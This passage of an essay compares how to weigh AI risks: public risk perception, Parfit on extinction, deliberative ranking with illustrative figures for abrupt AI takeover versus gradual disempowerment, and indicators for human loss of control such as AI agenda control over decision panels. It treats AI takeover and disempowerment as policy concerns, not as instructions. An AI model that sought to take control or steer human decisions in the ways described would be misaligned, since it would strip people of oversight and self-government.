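In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) defend the public's idea of risk, which they found was much richer than that of most technical experts because it included features such as danger to future generations. Our voter may be thinking about what a takeover would do to people who aren't born yet, which a count of expected deaths over the next decade would miss.

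This defence also strengthens the case for action on jobs. An expert who counts only deaths would give very little weight to diffuse economic harm, which kills few people directly. The richer idea of risk includes whether the people who bear a risk also get the benefits, and by that measure job losses could look worse than a takeover. Slovic's argument is a good reason to count more than deaths, but it doesn't justify spending ten times as much on one of the two risks.

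The same paper describes how people's values can be confused. Someone may be strongly averse to disasters that kill many people and still know that a plane crash with 500 deaths moves them no more than one with 300.

Sunstein is much less sympathetic to public fears. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) concluded that sensible law will follow statistical evidence and not ordinary people, who make many mistakes about risk. Sunstein (2002) described one such mistake in *Probability Neglect*. When an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is.

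His main evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. People typically said they would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance of losing it. When the threat was a short, painful electric shock, the probability made much less difference to what they would pay.

We can test our voter for probability neglect by changing the odds. Suppose she thinks a takeover would be 1,000 times as bad as diffuse economic harm, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The two risks deserve equal weight when:

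probability of takeover × 1,000 = 0.5 × 1

probability of takeover = 0.05 per cent

If she thinks the chance of a takeover is 5 per cent, her priorities make sense, and she could even defend spending more than ten times as much if the money were equally effective. If evidence convinces her that the chance is only 0.005 per cent, she should worry more about jobs. Sunstein's criticism applies if her priorities stay the same whatever the odds.

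But probability neglect can also make people too calm. Sunstein notes that people often treat a risk as zero once it seems small enough. Someone who considers an AI takeover absurd may ignore it whether the chance is one in a million or one in 50.

He also makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, when it may be sensible to focus on the worst case. This matters a lot for AI, because researchers' answers to the standard extinction question vary enormously. An expert who accuses the public of ignoring "the" probability therefore has to say which one. But the exception doesn't automatically justify focusing on the takeover, since nobody has reliable odds for gradual disempowerment either.

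Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, argue that Sunstein overlooked culture. They say that people's beliefs about risk reflect and reinforce their ideas of how society should work, and that fears that Sunstein calls irrational express those values. Handing decisions to cost-benefit experts would therefore, in their view, separate the law from citizens' views of a good society. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that anyone genuinely committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss such fears as failures of reasoning.

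This helps explain why two voters could react differently to the same forecast of job losses. One may see an injustice to workers, while the other sees ordinary competition. When they consider a takeover, one might mainly fear the companies that build AI, and the other the government that would regulate them.

Our voter's belief in self-government can be a good reason to think a takeover would be terrible, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. If cultural values change people's estimates of probability as well as their judgements of severity, the democratic argument defends only the judgements of severity. Kahan and colleagues recognise a related danger when they suggest that the best defence of Sunstein's approach may be that it keeps the law out of a divisive and illiberal fight over whose vision of society should win.

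The philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further and defends emotion itself, arguing that feelings such as fear, sympathy and indignation can help people recognise what is morally important about a risk. On this view, a voter's indignation when a company replaces its staff without consulting them may be a correct judgement that the staff deserved a say, and her dread of an AI takeover may reflect how much she values freedom.

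Emotions can alert people to things that statistics omit, but they can also fail to respond to serious harms. If people stay calm while they gradually lose influence over their government, their calm isn't good evidence that they're losing nothing valuable. Anyone who trusts feelings as judgements therefore needs a way to check them against each other and against facts that people haven't yet noticed.

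These positions overlap more than they appear to. Sunstein accepts that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard, and Slovic and his colleagues spent years documenting people's errors in judging probability. For AI, it is probably most defensible to let the public's values influence judgments of how bad each outcome would be, but to estimate the odds from evidence, even if the evidence is poor.

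### The last step to extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third. He expected most people to choose the first and second, because far more deaths separate them. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater, because the survivors of the second could rebuild civilisation and extinction would rule that out.

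Catastrophe aversion can't explain Parfit's view, which depends on the lost future and not on how many people die at once. With an exponent of 1.2, killing 99 per cent of people is 98.8 per cent as bad as killing everyone. For the last 1 per cent of deaths to account for most of the loss, the exponent would have to be about 69, which would make one crash that killed two people worse than 500 billion billion separate deaths.

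Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live in that future, more than a million for every person alive today. This estimate matters only to someone who thinks it is good for more happy people to exist. If morality concerns only people who already exist, extinction is just slightly worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about what most people think. They changed the near-extinction disaster to one that kills 80 per cent of people, to make recovery seem more plausible. They then asked participants who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order which difference was greater. Other versions of the question changed one thing at a time. The table shows the percentage who thought the step from 80 per cent killed to extinction was the greater loss.

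| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44 | 35 | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | – |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50 | 39 | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the victims and neglected the future. The zebra results fit this explanation, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras and so can think more about the species.

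The sterilisation version is especially relevant to slow catastrophes. If everyone became sterile, humanity would die out over a lifetime without mass killing. In Britain, the share who saw extinction as the greater loss doubled. The rise in the United States was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. So a sudden, violent ending may distract people from what makes extinction special. However, participants compared outcomes only within their own version, so the results don't show that they considered sterilisation worse than mass death.

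The effect of the reminder is harder to interpret. The researchers hinted at the answer they were looking for by telling people to consider the long-term consequences. They also said that humanity could recover if some people survived, so participants who had assumed that civilisation would collapse anyway may simply have changed their view of the facts. Even with the reminder, only half of the British participants agreed with Parfit.

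Large majorities agreed with Parfit in the version with a wonderful future, but that version described a world without war, crime or sadness. In a separate survey by Schubert and colleagues, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, about 86 per cent of those who answered the basic question agreed with Parfit without further prompting. They may have chosen the cause because they already agreed with him, or they may have learned the argument after taking up the cause.

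More recent surveys show that people can think human extinction would be bad without making its prevention a priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66 to 70 per cent of people in American and Chinese samples thought extinction within about a century would be bad. Most of the rest thought it would be neither good nor bad. Americans ranked preventing it sixth of eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

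Low probability doesn't seem to be the reason. The typical American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent, which is very high. But people said the chance would have to be about 30 per cent before prevention became society's highest priority. Participants were about equally likely to imagine a sudden extinction or a gradual one, so these results don't show which they would consider worse.

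### Permanent disempowerment without deaths

A formula based on deaths counts permanent disempowerment as zero loss if nobody dies. Parfit's argument can count it as a loss, because people could survive and still lose most of what makes the future valuable. The definition of existential catastrophe given earlier includes such outcomes, but the experiments by Schubert and colleagues concern only extinction.

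Permanence alone doesn't make the two outcomes equally bad. What matters is how good life would be without control:

loss = value of a future with human control − value of a future without it

Suppose a free future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Someone who cares mainly about happiness might value a rich, comfortable future under AI control at 90, a loss of 10. Someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good life might value the same future at 20, a loss of 80. If the AI systems treated people cruelly, the future's value could fall below 0, which would make losing control worse than extinction.

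Disempowerment therefore belongs in the same category as extinction when it is permanent and removes most of what people value about the future. A mild version, in which people remain healthy and prosperous, is much harder to judge, because people may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much freedom matters compared with comfort.

Speed has almost no effect on this calculation. If humanity could otherwise have lasted a million years, losing control in 2040 instead of 2060 would take away another 20 years, or 0.002 per cent of the total. Someone who accepts Parfit's reasoning should consider a slow, permanent loss of control practically as bad as a sudden one with the same result. The sudden one could still be worse for people alive at the time, particularly if it were violent.

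### Three tests for a public fear

**Would people endorse the fear on reflection?** Someone who realises that she fears a takeover mainly because of a film will probably decide that the film shouldn't affect government spending. If her fear is based on unfairness, she is less likely to change her mind. A good way to test catastrophe aversion is to state how many extra deaths it would allow. A person who supports an exponent of 1.2 should be willing to explain to 3,900 families why the government prevented one accident that would have killed 1,000 people instead of saving their relatives.

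Reflection won't always produce agreement. Half of the British participants still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder about the future, and they may have thought carefully. If people still disagree about a factor after they understand it, governments have to treat the disagreement as political.

People find it hard to judge a small probability or a large death toll without something to compare it with. In one American sample surveyed by Coleman and colleagues, 63 per cent agreed, when asked about extinction by itself, that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But 71 per cent of the same sample said the chance of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate before it should be the highest priority. At least a third of the sample must have contradicted themselves.

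Comparing two risks directly helps people notice such problems, and in the case of the London Underground it counts against catastrophe aversion. In the computer game described earlier, players also fled from large disasters but showed almost no lasting preference for small ones. But comparison doesn't fully correct these problems. Sunstein cites research in which people saw two reductions in the risk of serious injury, one three times as large as the other, and would pay only 20 per cent more for the larger one.

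An estimate of a disaster's harm may already include the reasons for treating large disasters as worse. Suppose a disaster kills 1,000 people directly and another 500 die because it destroyed the hospitals. An analyst who includes both groups gets 1,500 deaths. If she then raises that total to the power of 1.2 because large disasters destroy hospitals, the loss rises to about 6,476, and she has counted the effect of destroying the hospitals twice. Lost chances for correction can also be counted twice, as the previous section explained. But an estimate that treats extinction as eight billion deaths leaves out future generations, so anyone who cares about them still has to add that loss.

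## How can sudden and gradual AI risks be compared on equal terms?

The fairest way to compare very different risks is probably to describe them all in the same terms before anyone ranks them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method called deliberative risk ranking, in which people read about each risk, rank the risks alone, discuss them and rank them again. Applying the idea to AI risks, even with made-up numbers, shows how much the ranking depends on the weight people give to suddenness.

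### How deliberative ranking works

Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, explain that earlier ranking exercises had described risks in inconsistent ways, and nobody had checked whether the results were valid or whether another group would reproduce them. In a typical version of their method:

1. Researchers write a short summary of every risk, covering the same attributes each time, such as expected deaths per year and the most deaths in a single event.
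2. Each participant reads the summaries and ranks the risks alone.
3. She also ranks the attributes by importance. The researchers work out which ranking of the risks her priorities imply, and she considers why it differs from her own.
4. The participants discuss the risks and agree on a group ranking.
5. Each participant ranks the risks alone once more, and is free to disagree with the group.

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked the dangers facing pupils at a fictitious school. The managers' direct rankings were reasonably consistent with the rankings their priorities implied. Different groups also ranked the risks similarly, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Both results were weaker for one set of risks.

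Researchers have since tried the method on other hazards. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a test in China, where five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards. In 2012, 26 Americans ranked ten threats to their country, from hurricanes to terrorist attacks, in workshops lasting five to six hours. The next table shows the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings at the start and end.

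| Participants | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Risk managers, school risks | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Chinese groups, environmental risks | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| American threats, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| American threats, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| American threats, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

People could agree more because they learned the facts or because they gave in to the group. In the American workshops, participants' final rankings followed the group's ranking more closely than their own first attempt (regression coefficients of 0.66 and 0.36), so social pressure may explain some of the agreement. But the three groups worked separately and still produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.88.

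The main exception was a terrorist nuclear attack, which one group ranked first, another third and another sixth. Participants disagreed about how likely it was. Some pointed out that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought somebody eventually would. An AI takeover would probably divide people in the same way, because it has no precedent either.

After this discussion, the average ranking correlated 0.83 with expected deaths. Participants said the maximum number of deaths in a single event was among the attributes that concerned them most, and the delay before people fall ill was among those that concerned them least. This fits the psychometric results, in which dread was associated with killing many people at once and was only weakly related to delay.

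*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared deliberative ranking with a nationally representative American survey and found that deliberation produced better-informed rankings with fewer signs of bias. But people who volunteer for a six-hour workshop may be unusually thoughtful, which could explain part of the difference.

A final ranking also doesn't show where participants agreed, where they disagreed or which risks were hard to place. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *2000 Progress Report*, argue that decision-makers need a "thick description" of all three. For AI, that description may be more useful than the ranking.

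### One sheet for four AI scenarios

The sheet below uses the same six attributes to describe each of the four AI scenarios. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Attribute | Abrupt takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Diffuse economic harm | Epistemic erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it begins within 30 years | 2% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| People affected | 8 billion | 8 billion | 2 billion | 6 billion |
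| Severity per person | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Duration | 40 years | 40 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| Chance of correction | 10% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Quality of evidence | very low: no precedent | low: arguments and loose parallels | moderate: wage data and past automation | low: small studies and scattered data |

A severity of 1 is as bad as being dead. A severity of 0.25 means that four years of living with the harm are as bad as losing one year of life. The sheet caps duration at 40 years, roughly how long an average person alive today has left, so it leaves out future generations. Including them would make the harm from a takeover and permanent disempowerment far larger than diffuse economic harm.

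The severity row covers only how bad a loss is while it lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction by scoring people's influence from 0 to 1 and treating permanence separately. A score near 0 means people have little influence at that moment. Their disempowerment is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. The correction row covers whether they have such a way.

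Some arguments could fit in more than one row. Someone who agrees with Jedlička that people would fight back could estimate a lower chance that disempowerment begins or a higher chance that it is corrected, but shouldn't adjust both estimates for the same protests.

Multiplying the first five rows gives an expected loss in years of life, or the equivalent:

expected loss = chance it begins × people × severity × years × (1 − chance of correction)

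For the takeover, this is:

0.02 × 8 billion × 1 × 40 × 0.9 ≈ 5.8 billion years

The results below are in billions of years, with each scenario's rank in brackets. The first column leaves out the chance of correction, which ranks the scenarios in the same order as assuming that chance is equal for all four. The last column doubles the loss from a takeover to account for people's dread of it.

| Scenario | No weight for suddenness | Suddenness counts through correction | Dread added on top |
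|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt takeover | 6.4 (3rd) | 5.8 (2nd) | 11.5 (1st) |
| Gradual disempowerment | 12.0 (1st) | 7.2 (1st) | 7.2 (2nd) |
| Epistemic erosion | 7.2 (2nd) | 3.6 (3rd) | 3.6 (3rd) |
| Diffuse economic harm | 3.0 (4th) | 0.9 (4th) | 0.9 (4th) |

Allowing for correction moves the takeover above epistemic erosion, because people would have little time to stop it. Adding a dread bonus then moves it above gradual disempowerment, as any bonus of more than 25 per cent would. Adding the bonus is a mistake, because the sheet already includes the deaths and the low chance of correction.

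Dread can also be a harm in itself. The American workshops included psychological damage among their attributes, and the AI sheet could too. If a billion people worried about a takeover for ten years, at a severity of 0.01, the loss would be 0.1 billion years. People would suffer this loss even if no takeover happened, but it is too small to change the order.

The correction row is probably the hardest to fill in. Even assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from inequality and unemployment, but not from false information. Preventing a harm is different from correcting it later, but these estimates suggest that 70 per cent may be too optimistic for diffuse economic harm. At 40 per cent, the expected loss would double to 1.8 billion years and still rank last.

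### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

A sceptic could object that the probabilities are too uncertain for any table to constrain people's judgement. Someone who already fears a takeover will enter 20 per cent, someone who finds the idea silly will enter 0.1 per cent, and both will get the ranking they started with.

This is a serious objection, and the figures on the sheet support it. If the other numbers stay the same, the expected loss from a takeover is 0.3 billion years at a 0.1 per cent chance, the smallest of the four, and 58 billion at a 20 per cent chance, by far the largest. A government that published only the middle estimate would mislead people.

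The table can still show what someone has to believe to defend a ranking. Here, the takeover comes first if its chance of beginning is above 2.5 per cent. If the chance of gradual disempowerment is uncertain too, only the ratio between the two chances matters. The two risks have the same expected loss when:

chance of disempowerment ÷ chance of takeover = 1.5 ÷ severity of disempowerment

At a severity of 0.25, gradual disempowerment has to be six times as likely as a takeover to deserve equal weight. Someone who thinks a comfortable life without political influence is nearly as good as life today might choose 0.05, which raises the ratio to 30. Someone who considers such a life barely worth living might choose 0.75, which lowers it to two. Two people who rank the risks differently can therefore find out whether they disagree about the odds, which new evidence could settle, or about the value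 of freedom, which it probably couldn't.

When two risks are this close, their exact order matters little. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. If abrupt takeovers accounted for all of that, the takeover would rank first, even though its chance would be only one percentage point higher than on the sheet.

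Britain's list of slow risks gives no estimate for AI, and even a wide range would be more useful. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives future pandemics a 5–25 per cent likelihood and a catastrophic impact score. The government could publish a similarly wide range for job losses from AI.

### Measuring the loss of control

Estimates of slow harms would improve if people measured those harms. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision.

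Suppose a panel of five officials decides benefit appeals by majority vote, so any three of them can settle a case. A government then replaces the officials with AI systems one at a time. There are always ten possible groups of three, but who is in them changes:

| AI systems on the panel | Groups with only humans | Groups with only AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
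| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement raises the AI share of the seats by the same 20 percentage points, but after the third, the AI systems can outvote the humans. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in such groups for high-stakes decisions. They also recommend checking whether an organisation could still return decisions to people, which would directly test the correction row.

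Counting seats can miss a loss of control. AI systems might choose which options the panel sees, a danger that Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. Officials might also approve whatever an AI recommends. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests testing human overseers with cases they ought to flag. If an official catches 18 of 20 planted errors in her first year and 9 of 20 five years later, she is increasingly approving whatever the AI recommends, even though she still signs every decision.

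The post also warns that measures of AI use don't separate helpful uses from disempowering ones. In a related example from Sharma and colleagues, someone loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation, so she can still go where she wants. Rising AI use is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it isn't evidence of harm on its own.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a simpler indicator for AI companies: a list of what each company allows its AI systems to do and how much human approval each action needs. Companies that use AI agents already have to make these decisions, so writing them down would take little extra work. However, the list would only record official policy, which staff may not follow in practice.

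### Measuring what a society knows

Epistemic erosion is harder to measure than the membership of a panel. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes five indicators:

- how much widely seen media carries proof of where it came from
- how long a community takes to agree on whether something is genuine
- how much people's beliefs or behaviour change in controlled tests with synthetic content
- how much effort it takes to check a claim
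- how reliably people can trace a claim to its source

The second is probably the easiest to explain to the public. If people took six hours to agree that a video was fake in 2026 and six days in 2036, they could see the problem without a theory of knowledge.

Other indicators are easy to misread. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that people are sharing less knowledge in public. They may be learning less from each other, or they may be asking AI privately instead. The paper concludes that no single platform's figures can show which is happening. Direct tests of what people can do without AI would help. However, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that a loss of skills may take years to appear and that measuring a whole society's ability to know things is an unsolved problem.

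Early results can even be misleading. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first while their expertise gradually eroded. A hospital that checked only productivity in the first month would have considered the project a success.

### Reports that cover a decade

Slow harms also need reports that compare the present with a fixed starting point. Suppose the share of planted errors that officials catch falls by 0.5 per cent a month. Random variation would easily hide that in a monthly report, but after ten years the share has fallen by almost half:

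0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 0.55 of the original

The UK Government's analysis of slow risks is already a suitable place for such comparisons. The government describes the current edition as a snapshot and plans to publish a new one before the end of this Parliament. Reporting the same indicators in every edition would show how the risks change over time.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods like time-series forecasting or long-term studies could reveal a loss of human control before its worst effects occur. But somebody also has to act on the trend. A government could commit in advance to a public review whenever an indicator crosses a set threshold, such as a 10 per cent fall from its starting level.

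A review is a more realistic consequence than an automatic ban. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises against treating indicators of AI progress as trip wires, because AI has already crossed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional exams. It recommends using indicators to keep decision-makers informed. That may be too weak for slow harms, since officials can stay informed for years without deciding anything. A compulsory review would at least require them to explain any inaction.

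### Arbitrary thresholds and false alarms

Any threshold will be partly arbitrary. Saeri and colleagues say this about their own 10 per cent threshold for catastrophic harm, because small changes to their severity scale could have moved some risks across it. For a slow harm, the exact threshold may matter less than having one. If an indicator falls by 0.5 per cent a month, a 10 per cent threshold triggers a review after 22 months and a 15 per cent threshold after 33. Either review would come long before a crisis in year 20.

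People will also try to game the measures. A department that must show its officials still overrule AI could tell them to reverse a few trivial decisions each week. Planted errors would be harder to game, unless officials learned to recognise them. AI companies control much of the best data, such as the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. A company could stop publishing results when they became embarrassing.

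Campaigners, politicians and rival companies could manufacture alarm as well, by picking a convenient starting year or reporting only the worst indicator. Choosing the indicators and the starting year in advance makes this harder, but long lists produce false alarms even when everyone is honest. Suppose a government tracks 20 independent indicators and each has a 5 per cent chance of crossing its threshold by luck in any year. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

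1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

If a review required three indicators to cross their thresholds in the same year, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 8 per cent. But the warning would come later if a real decline showed up in only one or two indicators at first.
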